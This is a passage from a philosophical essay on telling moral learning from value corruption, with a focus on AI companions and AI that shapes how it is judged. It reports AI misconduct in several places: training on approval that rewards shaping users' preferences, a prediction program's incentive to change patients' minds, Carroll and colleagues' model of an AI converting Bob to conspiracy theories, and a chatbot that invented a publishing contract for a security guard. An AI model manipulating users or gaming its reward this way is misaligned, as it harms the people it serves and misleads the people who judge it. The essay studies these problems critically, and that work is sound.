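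Aggregating ratings across generations would be a poor safeguard against such an institution. Suppose it taught everyone born under it to rate it at 8, and a million people lived under it for each person alive when it began. Even if everyone in the founding generation rated it at 0, its average would be almost 8. The founders could then cite the approval of later generations in its favour, even though they had chosen the values that led those generations to approve.

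## Telling moral learning from the corruption of values

An institution that teaches people to approve of it is an extreme case. Schools also teach values, and nobody dismisses an adult's belief that slavery is wrong because a teacher helped form it. If neither present nor later values automatically take priority, how they changed might show which deserve weight. Some changes look like learning and others like damage, but it is hard to say what separates them without assuming that one set of values is correct.

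### The fox and the grapes

In an old fable, a fox cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The social theorist Jon Elster made the fox the standard example of an adaptive preference, which people form because they believe they cannot have the alternative. Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) uses the story against utilitarians who judge policies by how well they satisfy people's wants. Since the fox doesn't want the grapes, keeping them from him seems to do him no harm. But he stopped wanting them only because he expected to go without, so his indifference cannot justify keeping them from him.

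A girl might likewise stop inviting her classmates round because they all go home to their AI companions, and then decide that friends are boring. If surveyed, she would then say she was content with the friends she has.

Giving up an unattainable want is not always a bad sign. A runner with a ruined knee may deliberately take up swimming and learn to love it. Elster calls this character planning and does not object to it. *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* (Colburn, 2011) argues that Elster never properly explains how the runner differs from the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. The difference can't be just that the fox adapts unconsciously, because people also become hungry without deciding to, and hunger doesn't threaten their autonomy.

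Other writers use the term "adaptive preferences" more broadly. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* contrasts Elster's unconscious mechanism with the wider idea that people have adapted if they feel better off than their circumstances warrant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* discusses people who unconsciously fit their preferences to oppressive social conditions.

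To apply the broader idea, someone has to judge how good a person's circumstances are, and the person may disagree with that judgment. Serene Khader accepts this. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, she faults adaptive preferences because they fail to lead to a flourishing life, not because they lack autonomy. Martha Nussbaum also relies on an ideal of a good life, and Terlazzo objects that this denies people one kind of respect they are owed.

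In *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring*, Dorsey (2017) argues that the focus on adaptation is a mistake. According to *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* (2021), he thinks some other moral consideration explains what is wrong with these preferences. This seems right, at least in many cases. A teenager who loses interest in cigarettes because no shop will sell him any has adapted much as the fox did, but few people would worry about him. People worry about the girl because they think friends are good for her.

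Terlazzo (2018), in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?*, adds that transformative experiences can make the same adaptive preference bad for someone from the standpoint of one time and good from that of another. The girl's taste for solitude might be bad for her by the values she had at six and good by those she has at thirty. Calling her preference adaptive therefore doesn't settle which values should count.

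### Judging a change by its process

We can avoid relying on a standard of welfare by looking only at how a preference came about. A change of values would pass this process test if nobody deceived the people concerned, bypassed their reasoning or took away their alternatives. The philosopher John Christman proposed a condition of this kind in 1991. Roughly, people are autonomous with respect to a desire if they did not resist its development when they attended to it, or would not have resisted if they had attended to it. Their reflection must also be unimpaired and free of self-deception.

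Christman's condition is historical, because it concerns how the desire developed as well as what the person thinks of it now. Colburn uses an example of Marilyn Friedman's to show why present approval may not be enough. A woman brought up to obey her husband doesn't want to wash the dishes, and wishes she didn't have such disobedient desires. If autonomy meant acting on the desires one approves of having, she would become more autonomous by crushing her reluctance. Friedman suggests that the reluctance may be the more autonomous part of her.

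Colburn's own view is that the fox's preference is faulty because it results from covert influence, meaning that he can hold it only while unaware of what explains it. The fox could hardly go on thinking the grapes sour if he knew he thought so only because they were out of reach, but the runner knows why she took up swimming. This suggests testing a value by telling people how they came to hold it and seeing whether they keep it.

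Other cases are less clear. An AI that persuades people in conversation, as some have done in experiments, could use only true statements and still pick the ones most likely to change each listener's mind. The listener would have reasons for the new opinion but might never have heard the reasons against it.

Small children are a bigger problem for the process test. A three-year-old can do little reasoning about the values they absorb, so every childhood would fail the test if it were applied strictly, with or without AI companions. A more useful test would be whether children later hear serious criticism of the way they grew up, and whether they could live differently if it convinced them.

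Even then, the way people's values change doesn't always show whether the new values are better. People can talk themselves into cruelty in an open debate. Brazilian viewers may have absorbed ideas about women's freedom from television serials without anyone giving them an argument, yet many people would call that change an improvement.

### Judging a change by what people would think on reflection

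The reflection test compares a change with people's idealised values, the values they would hold if they were better informed and had reflected more carefully. The test allows for mistakes by both generations. Today's parents may fear companions because of a false rumour, and the people who grow up with them may approve because they have never heard about the harm.

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein use a test of this kind for nudges, which are ways of presenting a choice that make people more likely to pick one option without removing any, such as listing the healthy dishes first on a cafeteria menu. Under their "as judged by themselves" test, a nudge is legitimate if the people it influenced would judge afterwards that it had left them better off. In *Nudging for changing selves*, Pettigrew (2023) takes the test to be about what those people would judge if they had all the relevant evidence,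 unlimited time to think and no irrational habits of thought.

Paul and Sunstein pointed out that the test goes wrong when the nudge changes people's values, a difficulty that several critics of nudging also raise, according to Fabian and Dold (2022), in *Agentic preferences*. Pettigrew shows how with two people whom a government nudges into adopting a child. His figures give the value each person places on the two lives:

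| | Staying childless | Becoming a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Happy parent, before adopting | 12 | 8 |
| Happy parent, after adopting | 4 | 128 |
| Unhappy parent, before adopting | 120 | 128 |
| Unhappy parent, after adopting | 8 | 12 |

The parent will be delighted afterwards, so the nudge passes the test. But the government has pushed this person towards a life they did not want, knowing that living it would change what they wanted. More information and clearer thinking do not prevent this, because the happy parent is not making a mistake.

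An obvious fix is to require that the person approve of the nudge both before and after it. This protects the happy parent, who prefers beforehand to stay childless. But it allows the nudge for the unhappy parent, who prefers parenthood both before (128 to 120) and after (12 to 8). That parent ends up with a life they value at 12, when they would have gone on valuing a childless life at 120.

Pettigrew keeps the requirement of approval at both times but applies it to weighted values, using his method for combining a person's earlier and later selves. If the present self gets three quarters of the weight, parenthood scores:

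Unhappy parent: 0.75 × 128 + 0.25 × 12 = 99

Happy parent: 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 128 = 38

Staying childless is worth 120 to the unhappy parent, so the government may not nudge them. But it is worth only 12 to the happy parent, so the government may nudge them, even though theirs was the case that raised the problem. With these figures, the present self would need about 97% of the weight to rule out that nudge. If a person's later enthusiasm is strong enough, it can still outweigh almost any reluctance they feel beforehand.

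Pettigrew limits this by requiring the government to find out what weights people give their different selves, which he admits is hard. If someone has not settled on any weights, the government must not pick them itself, and needs strong evidence that the person would choose weights favouring the nudge. His reason is that a government, or anyone else with great power over people's lives, should not be shaping what they want out of life, even though they might sincerely endorse their new values on reflection. He compares such influence to party propaganda in schools. The same objection would apply to a large manufacturer of AI companions, however happy its customers were.

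### Humanity's idealised values

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004), an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, proposes a collective version of the reflection test. He wanted a goal for an AI far more capable than people, but he did not want its programmers to write their own moral opinions into it, because they might be wrong.

Yudkowsky starts with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, when it is in box B. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's decision is for box A but his volition is for box B. Fred would agree at once if somebody told him where the diamond was, so working out his volition requires imagining only a small change in him. Other volitions would require much larger changes, and the present Fred might need years of education to accept them or might never understand them.

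Coherent extrapolated volition applies this idea to everyone together. The AI would work out what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had developed further in each other's company. It would act only where those wishes agreed. A strong, settled wish held by 10% of people could outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%, so this isn't a majority vote.

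Yudkowsky would also require less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If our distant future selves would probably prize cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, that would be a poor reason to make people eat it now, but a decent reason to stop anyone from destroying all the cheesecakes. By the same reasoning, an AI could protect the option of having human friends or AI companions without pushing people towards either.

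Our present values should not automatically rule out a change. Yudkowsky imagines Americans of 1800 looking at the America of 2000. Some would be glad that slavery had ended, but he thinks even most abolitionists would recoil from interracial marriage. He expects any good future to contain something that would horrify us. He may be right, but a terrible future would horrify us too, so we cannot use our horror to tell a good future from a terrible one.

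Yudkowsky accepts that different starting definitions of volition may lead to different final ones, each satisfactory by its own standard. He doesn't much mind, provided the result is a good place to live. In his later *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, he reserves the proposal for people who are extremely confident that they can give an AI such a complicated goal.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, is less comfortable with the possibility of several answers. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (Carlsmith, 2026), he describes how philosophers adjust their intuitions and principles until the two fit together, and notes that they can still disagree about which fit to endorse. He also objects more broadly to idealised values because there are many ways to idealise a person, they may produce different values, and nothing marks one of them as correct.

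Suppose an altruist has to decide whether their idealised self would read a novel that contains no false statements but turns most of its readers into egoists. The change looks like brainwashing before they read it but like insight afterwards. Full information doesn't help them decide, since they may already know exactly what the novel would do to them.

People could choose a method of idealisation by their present attitudes, but then nothing would correct those attitudes if they were mistaken. Choosing it by their idealised attitudes would be circular. It also isn't enough that people approve of a process after going through it, because successful brainwashing would meet that condition.

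The objection leaves the reflection test with a smaller role. Very different idealisations of the same person might still agree in rejecting some things, such as torturing cats for fun. If nearly every reasonable way of reflecting on a change leads people to reject it, that is good evidence against the change. When different ways of reflecting lead to different conclusions, people have to choose between those ways on other grounds.

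### Judging a change by its results

A result test judges new values by their effects. Theories of moral progress suggest two signs of improvement. One, the theme of Peter Singer's *The Expanding Circle* (1981), is that people extend concern to those they used to ignore. The other, which Philip Kitcher emphasises, is that a change helps people solve the problems of living together. Kitcher's view is close to the pragmatist account of values as tools.

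The abolition of slavery meets both criteria, and Yudkowsky uses it as an example of the moral growth he wants an AI to carry further. He expects future people to be appalled by something we consider normal, and his candidates include keeping chimpanzees in cages and sending children to school.

Enslaved people had always counted their suffering as a problem, so their complaint did not depend on values that abolition later produced. A slaveholder who did not count that suffering could have replied that abolition solved no problem. Because the complaint came first, the result test does more than confirm the values of the side that won. This case suggests looking for complaints that existed before the change and that the change answered.

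Extending moral concern is a less reliable sign of moral learning. People disagree about whether to extend it to embryos, and almost nobody wants to extend it to cars. Whether an extension is progress depends on whether the new beneficiaries have interests that matter.

### The end of loneliness

In one hypothetical case, an AI companion ends its adult users' loneliness and is so good that, within ten years, they no longer want human friends, partners or visitors. They are healthy and cheerful, and the manufacturer told them honestly to expect this.

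Psychologists often define loneliness as a gap between the company people want and the company they have. Suppose a man wants ten hours of company a week and gets four, so he is six hours short. A club that finds him another six hours closes the gap:

10 − 10 = 0

The technology closes it too, by taking away both the wish and the company:

0 − 0 = 0

A survey that measured only this gap would record the same success for both.

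The first users would probably pass the process test. They knew what might happen, their friends were still available, and they may still prefer the companion after someone explains how their wishes changed. A later user might accept a companion after her friends have all stopped answering the door, and then decide that people were never much fun. She would resemble the fox, even though she lost her alternatives through other people's free choices and nobody deceived her or set out to isolate her.

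For the reflection test, an idealised user would need to know both ways of life well, and the order in which she encountered them could matter. After 30 years of friendship, she might try the companion and find it better in every way she cares about. If she had the companion first, she might never learn to enjoy talking to someone who is tired, contradicts her or needs a favour, and so never find out what friendship can be like. The result could also depend on whom we idealise, even if everyone knows all the facts. Idealised versions of today's adults might reject the companion because many of them want to be people who need others, while idealised users might accept it because they no longer have that wish.

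By the result test, the technology does something important, because it relieves loneliness, which hurts and which lonely people already complain about. But it gives what they asked for only to those who want the pain to stop, not to those who want a friend. Users would probably also care less about other people. They might come to care about their companions, but this would extend their moral concern only if companions had interests of their own.

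Some results would count as bad by both sets of values. If a user has a stroke and nobody calls round for a week, she will mind even if she never wanted visitors. If this happened often, members of that society could themselves recognise the problem. Reliable alarms and good nurses would largely remove this objection, but people would still disagree about whether human company is worth having when nobody wants it.

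On these facts, there is a fair case that the change corrupted the values of people who lost their friends first and then stopped wanting any. None of the tests establishes that it corrupted the values of the early users.

### If there are moral facts, and if there are not

A moral realist thinks that some things are good or bad whatever anyone thinks of them. On this view, the question of whether the users' lives lack something valuable has a correct answer, and the three tests provide evidence about it. Honest argument matters because it is more likely than manipulation to lead to the truth. If many different kinds of reflection lead to the same conclusion, that is some reason to think it is correct. If the users can no longer appreciate friendship, a realist could give their approval little weight, just as one might discount the opinion of a wine taster who has lost their sense of smell.

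But realism does not show that today's adults are right. Their attachment to human company might be a habit left over from a time when people who were alone soon died. A realist therefore has a reason to want some people to keep living with friends and without companions, so that someone can notice if everyone else has made a mistake.

For an anti-realist, no moral fact independent of people's attitudes determines whether a change in values is learning or corruption. People can still be wrong about ordinary facts, as the fox was about the grapes, and can still fail to live up to their own standards. But once those errors are corrected, "corruption" means a change that people reject by standards they endorse. The users could also call it corruption if someone tried to make them want friends again. Yudkowsky thinks there is probably no single unifying moral theory to discover, and expects that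 people will have to reach the answer partly by making decisions.

An anti-realist who values friendship can therefore oppose the technology without claiming that its future users would be mistaken. The people deciding can get useful advice from what those users would think and from what today's adults would think on reflection, but they still have to choose how far to follow it.

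## AI that can change how it is judged

Unlike the contraceptive pill that Dutch doctors approved of, AI can answer questions about whether it should be used. A mother may ask a chatbot whether her son is old enough for an AI companion, and a legislator may have one summarise the research or draft a speech. In experiments, AI systems have changed people's opinions in conversation. Manufacturers can also train an AI system on its users' approval, which was not possible with earlier technologies such as the plough.

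An AI system may affect how people judge it more directly than earlier technologies did. Television could broadcast programmes that praised television, but every viewer saw the same ones. An AI system can answer each parent differently, and its makers can adjust it according to which answers parents liked.

### Two ways to raise a score

Preference shaping means changing what people want, whether or not anyone intends it, so that they come to approve of what they are given. Ordinary training methods could lead to it. Suppose a manufacturer uses children's reactions to improve its companion:

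1. The companion replies to similar remarks in slightly different ways.
2. Children rate their conversations, or the manufacturer records how soon they come back.
3. Training makes the kinds of reply that led to high scores more common.
4. The manufacturer repeats the process with the new version.

Scores can rise because the companion has become more helpful or because the children have changed. A girl who has quarrelled with a friend may give a high rating to a companion that helps her apologise. But if the companion often remarks that friends let people down, she may come to expect less of her friends and rate the companion more highly from then on. Scores do not record why a child was pleased, so training can reinforce either kind of reply without anyone at the company planning it.

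A system that only predicts what people want can have the same effect. Sharadin points out in *Predicting and Preferring* that we can correct an inaccurate prediction by changing either the prediction or the world. A weather model cannot make it rain, but people often learn what a system has predicted about them, and this can change their preferences. A streaming service that predicts someone will like a certain kind of film shows them more of it, and people tend to grow fonder of things they see often (the mere exposure effect).

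Sharadin is mainly concerned with programs that would tell doctors which treatment an unconscious patient would want. In one imagined conversation, a program called Happy Patient has predicted that a patient prefers radiation to surgery, but she says she would rather have surgery. The two treatments work equally well, yet the doctor offers to show her gruesome pictures of surgical mishaps to change her mind, because her choice would lower the program's accuracy score. Nobody would accept this from a doctor, and Sharadin argues that researchers should not test such programs on patients until they can show that the programs have no incentive to do something similar. Sharadin knows of no way to show this.

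Some invented figures show how large the incentive could be. Suppose 60 of 100 patients prefer surgery. A program that predicts surgery for everyone is right 60 times. With better medical histories, it might learn to tell the patients apart and be right 75 times. But if it tells every patient that they prefer surgery, and 20 of the other 40 come to agree, it is right 80 times without learning anything about them.

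Whether a program can improve its score by changing people's minds depends on how its developers train it. It cannot do so if they use a fixed set of answers that patients gave years ago, because no prediction can alter those answers. But changing minds can improve the score if the training data come from people who have seen earlier predictions, as a streaming service's viewing records do. An unconscious patient cannot hear a prediction, so Sharadin's argument is stronger for patients who consult such a program while they are awake.

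### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, gave the problem a mathematical form. AI alignment is the attempt to make AI systems act as people want. Researchers usually represent what a person wants with a single reward function, a fixed rule that scores whatever the system does. Carroll and colleagues replace this with a model they call a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, which has five parts:

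- the situations that can arise, *s*
- the person's possible cognitive states, *θ*, which include anything that affects their evaluations, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions
- the actions available to the AI, *a*
- the probability of each next situation and cognitive state, given the current ones and the AI's action
- a reward function *R*(*θ*) for each cognitive state, which scores every action as a person in that state would

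In this model, the AI's action can change both the world and the person who evaluates it.

In their simplest example, an AI can either show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Showing them to him turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and leaving him alone returns him to his natural state. In that state, Bob scores being left alone at 10 and being shown conspiracy theories at −100. Once he is a conspiracy theorist, he scores being left alone at −100 and being shown more of them at 100. If the AI makes this choice once a day for three days, the totals depend on which of Bob's preferences count:

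| Preferences used to score each day | Leave Bob alone | Show him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Initial, *R*(*θ* at the start) | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 |
| Current, *R*(*θ* on that day) | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |
| Final, *R*(*θ* at the end) | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | 100 + 100 + 100 = 300 |

An AI that maximises the score by Bob's initial preferences leaves him alone. If it uses his current preferences, it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, because two good days outweigh one bad one. If it uses his final preferences, it does the same even over a single day, because Bob no longer objects by the end of the day, and the total is 100 for showing him conspiracy theories and 10 for leaving him alone.

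Following initial preferences looks safest here, but it can also give bad results. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI first learns what he wants, it will keep him that way and, if he later changes his mind, try to change it back. In another example, adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would dislike the life. An AI that follows his initial preferences encourages him to write, even after he comes to hate it.

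Philosophers already knew of similar problems within a single life. Carroll and colleagues add that developers already choose between these sets of preferences, often without realising it. A recommender system that learns from clicks roughly maximises people's current preferences. Developers commonly train chatbots by having people compare replies after reading them, which is closer to using final preferences and can reward a reply for flattering its reader or hiding information. The match is only approximate, because someone who compares two replies for five minutes is unlikely to acquire new values, whereas someone who talks to a companion for years might.

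The length of time over which a system's score is added up also matters. Judged by Bob's current preferences, two days would be too short for the influence to pay off, since the totals would be 0 for showing him conspiracy theories and 20 for leaving him alone. Over a long enough period, even a small gain can pay off. If being shown conspiracy theories were worth only 11 a day to Bob after his conversion, compared with 10 a day for being left alone beforehand, the AI would still do better by converting him if it had at least 112 days:

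−100 + 111 × 11 = 1,121

112 × 10 = 1,120

Carroll and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for a class of cases in which the change is permanent. Developers could make a system consider only the next few minutes, but this would not remove every bad incentive. For example, clickbait headlines get clicks today but make readers distrust the site later, and only a system that looks further ahead takes that distrust into account.

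Adding up Bob's scores also assumes that he uses the same scale before and after he changes. If the converted Bob recorded his enthusiasm as 10 instead of 100, leaving him alone would be better by his current preferences, however long the AI had. Pettigrew had the same problem when comparing the values of one person's different selves. Counting clicks avoids having to solve it, but a click may not be worth the same to the person before and after the change.

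### Which influence is acceptable

The same mathematics can describe influence that most people would find harmless. Carroll and colleagues imagine Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone on the couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want to be nudged now, but once energised she will be glad of it and want to be nudged in future. Her scores are the same as Bob's. Anyone who thinks the AI should nudge Diana but leave Bob alone must rely on something other than the scores, such as whether each of them could hear the other side or would approve after careful reflection.

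Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for an AI, including the three in the table, and find that each either encourages bad influence or is too cautious to be useful. One objective evaluates the AI's actions by the preferences people would have had without the AI. For children with AI companions, these are the values they would have developed growing up without one, which nobody can observe.

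Carroll and colleagues also propose an objective of their own, which allows only behaviour that is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences the person could come to have. In both Bob's and Diana's cases, only doing nothing meets this condition. The objective is like requiring both generations to accept a technology, which meant declining companions when the decision was a simple yes or no.

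All these results assume that the designers know exactly what people want in each state and how they will change, so better data would not remove the difficulty. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the model could also represent a society, with its combined preferences in place of one person's. An AI that maximised the satisfaction of a society's final preferences would be following the rule that later values decide, and it could help to produce those values.

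In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) think that under the most cautious objective, the best choice would often be to do nothing. They also argue that an AI's design can't be neutral because, like anything that structures how people interact, it expands some possibilities and restricts others. They propose letting an AI influence people within limits. These include limits on how much conflict it may create between people's short-term wants, goals, identity and values, and on how dissatisfied people may be at the end with the way things went.

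These limits would rule out some bad influence. An AI that kept a man up all night watching videos he was ashamed of in the morning would probably break both. But they might not protect Bob, who would be quite satisfied as a conspiracy theorist and might feel no inner conflict. A girl torn between her companion and her friends would also feel less conflict if she stopped caring about her friends. Kanwal and Tran also want to protect people from manipulation and false beliefs, and people in such cases would have to rely mostly on those safeguards.

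They distinguish what a system does from how designers and institutions arrange people's interactions with it, which helps in deciding who is responsible. A companion's remark about unreliable friends may be a result of training, but a manager decided to send the child a notification whenever she had been away for a day. A regulator could ban the notification, but that would not fix what the system has learned to say.

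### What AI can tell people before they choose

Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, argues that AI cannot tell people how much they would value life after a transformative choice, though knowing this might help them choose. The argument assumes that the person is rational, that the AI draws correct conclusions from whatever relevant data exist, and that the person can roughly judge how accurate those conclusions are. These assumptions are generous to AI, so if it fails under them, the failure is not due to the mistakes of present systems.

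An AI could learn from people who have already made the choice, but it would face Pettigrew's problem of comparing figures recorded on different scales. Villiger doubts that we can find the two matching points needed to convert one person's scale into another's. Researchers could ask parents for ratings from "extremely unliked" to "extremely liked", but people may understand these words differently, and how much they like an outcome is only part of its value. The AI could also try to infer preferences from behaviour, as streaming services do, but childless people's behaviour reveals little about how much they would value parenthood, because they do not know this themselves.

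Personal data help less than one might expect. Some bioethicists have proposed programs that would use a patient's emails and social media posts to predict what the patient would want. A similar program for prospective parents might count how many baby videos someone watches. This count is informative only if there is a general pattern, such as that people who watch more of these videos enjoy parenthood more. The program would then place the person in a narrower reference class, without showing how they in particular will value being a parent. Villiger describes this as a dilemma, because the available evidence about parenthood comes from other people's values, while the evidence about this person's own values does not concern parenthood.

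Villiger also considers a digital twin, a chatbot trained on a prospective parent's personal data and then changed as parenthood would change them. The prospective parent could talk to it and get used to the person they might become. But the chatbot would only imitate a parent, and Villiger sees no reason to think talking to it would work better than talking to a real parent who was once similar to them.

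The dilemma looks less serious when many people have already made the choice. Patients can reasonably rely on a doctor's prediction of how a drug will affect them, which is based on its effects on other people. Suppose researchers interview 10,000 people before they have children and again three years after the birth, and an AI uses the interviews to make predictions for 1,000 new parents. It tells 500 of them that they will be glad they had a child, and 450 of them are. Of the other 500, only 100 are glad. A similar person who has not yet decided would learn a good deal from the AI's prediction. The ratings would be crude, but Villiger accepts that people can choose rationally with approximate information. With this much evidence, the claim that AI cannot enable a rational choice seems too strong.

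Even accurate predictions have two limits. First, parents who are glad they had children are judging by values that parenthood may have changed. An AI could predict that change too, but Villiger points out that predictions cannot settle the normative question of how much weight to give present and future preferences. Second, even an ideal AI would have no earlier users to learn from when a technology is new, so Villiger's argument is strongest in that case.

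### When drift looks like a choice

An AI can also influence a decision by determining which options people consider, even if everything it tells them is true. Ji calls one result of this the "illusion of opting". People seem to be making a meaningful choice about their future, but they are losing the ability to question how the options were presented and may really be drifting.

Ji begins with a security guard in Guangdong, China, who wrote poems in his spare time. A chatbot praised them for months, then claimed to have negotiated a publishing contract with an advance of 100,000 yuan and 30% of the royalties. It told him where to meet an agent, but the meeting never happened. After he realised the chatbot had made everything up, he printed more than 500 pages of their conversations and took a train to the company's office to ask for an explanation.

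Ji's more ordinary example is a student who chooses computer science because AI has made the subject look valuable to employers, while AI is taking over simple programming tasks and making junior jobs harder to get. Neither example clearly shows a new kind of harm. The guard was misled by a falsehood, and students chose declining trades long before AI. Ji replies that AI can turn vague hopes into a definite plan so quickly that people don't have time to test it against experience or other people's advice. That is plausible, but the examples don't show how often it happens.

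The idea is more convincing when applied to a public decision. Suppose a ministry asks an AI how to help lonely children, and it suggests introducing companions at age three, at age five or at the start of school. Ministers hold hearings, compare costs and choose age five. They deliberate seriously and in public, but nobody considers hiring more youth workers or not intervening. A list written by civil servants could have the same fault, but if every ministry and opposition party consulted the same system, fewer people would be likely to notice what was missing.

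Ji proposes three remedies:

- "Existential honesty" means that an AI system makes clear what it cannot predict, which values its advice assumes and which alternatives it leaves out.
- "Ecological rationality" means fitting advice to people's circumstances, since a recommendation that is one of many for a wealthy student may be the only guidance a poor one gets.
- "Counterfactual reparation" means keeping records of why a system recommended a path, and helping people return to the alternatives if it goes wrong.

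The first remedy would help the ministry most, because officials could check whether the list included a plan without companions. It would help less with values. A system can state that it assumes loneliness is bad, but this does not show whether a child who no longer wants friends is still missing something.

### Using AI to decide about AI

Together, these problems make it hard for a society to use AI to decide about AI. Suppose legislators ask an AI to summarise trials of AI companions, draft the options and predict their effects. Voters then discuss the proposals with chatbots, and an AI analyses a survey of children who have companions. The evidence, the options and the standards people use to judge them may all favour AI, but they support it less than they appear to if AI has influenced them.

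Some of this would be a problem even if the AI were unbiased. Suppose three advisers each have a 70% chance of being right about whether companions harm children's sleep, and their mistakes are independent. The probability that at least two of them are right is:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

If all three repeat what the same AI told them, they are right or wrong together, and the probability that they are right is only 0.7. Legislators who see three reports agree may think they have more evidence than they do.

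Other evidence would be more independent. Researchers can measure sleep with equipment unconnected to the companions, and statisticians can repeat an AI's calculations from the original records. Companions cannot have influenced complaints that parents made before the companions arrived. But such evidence mostly helps with factual questions. To decide whether it matters that children spend less time with each other, the legislators have to rely on people's values, and in a country where most people talk to AI every day, few people's values will be entirely independent of it.

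An obvious reply is that human advisers have never been neutral either. Carroll and colleagues list advertising, political campaigns, therapy, education and government nudges as established ways of influencing people. Ji accepts that families, teachers, markets and institutions always shape what people hope for. A newspaper may depend on advertising from the companies it reports on, and a teacher who advises against AI companions may fear losing their job. A society that could use advice only from uninfluenced people could never decide anything.

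This reply defeats the demand for perfectly neutral inputs. But replacing many human advisers with a few AI systems would leave people with fewer conflicting views to compare, as would happen if children all confided in AI companions from two or three manufacturers. However, a person who has heard only one side may get a fairer account from an AI than from anyone nearby.

AI could also improve people's judgement. Clarke and Whittlestone describe a "Socratic" role in which a system helps people reach better moral decisions themselves by finding evidence for different positions, clarifying concepts and checking arguments. Elicit, an early AI research assistant, had a tool that pointed out biases that might affect a user's thinking about a dilemma. Clarke and Whittlestone also warn that groups could use AI to tailor persuasion to each listener, and that society could split into communities that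 hardly talk to each other. They ask whether researchers could collect data to measure how much a system helps its users rather than persuades them.

Such a measure would be valuable because people cannot tell the two apart from approval alone, as with Paul and Healy's economics students. Legislators could also have systems from rival manufacturers check each other's answers. This should expose many errors about a particular product, but the manufacturers would all have a commercial interest in the country adopting AI.

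## How far AI already shifts people's judgements

The problems of using AI to decide about AI matter less if AI has little influence on what people think. Experiments from 2026 show that one conversation with an AI can change an adult's opinion considerably, at least for a while. Researchers know much less about whether AI changes people's values, and even less about whether people then use their changed values to judge AI.

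### One open conversation and eight covert weeks

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, which measured opinions, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a person or an AI. The table shows how far they moved towards the persuader's side, compared with people who had chatted to an AI about something non-political.

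| Persuader | Average shift (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Champion debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as the debaters did. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without this restriction, compared with 12 under it. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up.

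The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for talking to a professional fundraiser. An earlier study by Hackenburg and others, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), also found sizeable effects on behaviour, but a conversation that changes opinions more does not necessarily change behaviour more.

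Most of these effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither was any effect on donations.

AI influence seems to be much weaker when it is spread over ordinary use than when it comes in one openly persuasive conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a standard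 deviation measures how much people's answers vary), while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. These effects were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users to sit through an argument. Their result is also evidence against the simplest worry about AI companions, that occasional remarks would gradually persuade children that friends are unreliable. But a child who confides in a companion often talks about friends, whereas economic policy may seldom come up when people ask a chatbot for recipes. A three-year-old also has no settled view of what friends are for, unlike the participants, who already held a view that the chatbot had to overcome.

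Small effects could also add up, depending on how they fade. A year contains six and a half periods of eight weeks, so without any fading the covert effect would grow each year by:

6.5 × 0.034 ≈ 0.22

The follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues suggests that there would be a lot of fading, since only about 15% of the AI's effect remained after roughly ten months. If effects fade at a steady rate, about 70% of an effect survives each eight weeks, and the total levels off at:

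0.034 ÷ (1 − 0.7) ≈ 0.11

This is less than a third of the effect of one open conversation. But if most of each effect fades quickly and the remaining 15% is permanent, the total grows by about 0.03 standard deviations a year and reaches half a standard deviation after 15 years. Neither experiment lasted long enough to show which assumption is more accurate, and people might react differently to the hundredth argument than to the first.

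Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that there is no evidence of superhuman persuasion outside studies, although every political campaign and intelligence agency could use it. Simon (2026) also thinks, in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, that it may be hard to turn persuasive ability into real influence. This is reassuring about elections, where a large swing would be noticeable, but a slow change in what people expect of their friends would be much easier to miss.

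### Changes in moral judgement

An opinion about economic policy is not a value. Two small experiments come closer by measuring moral judgements.

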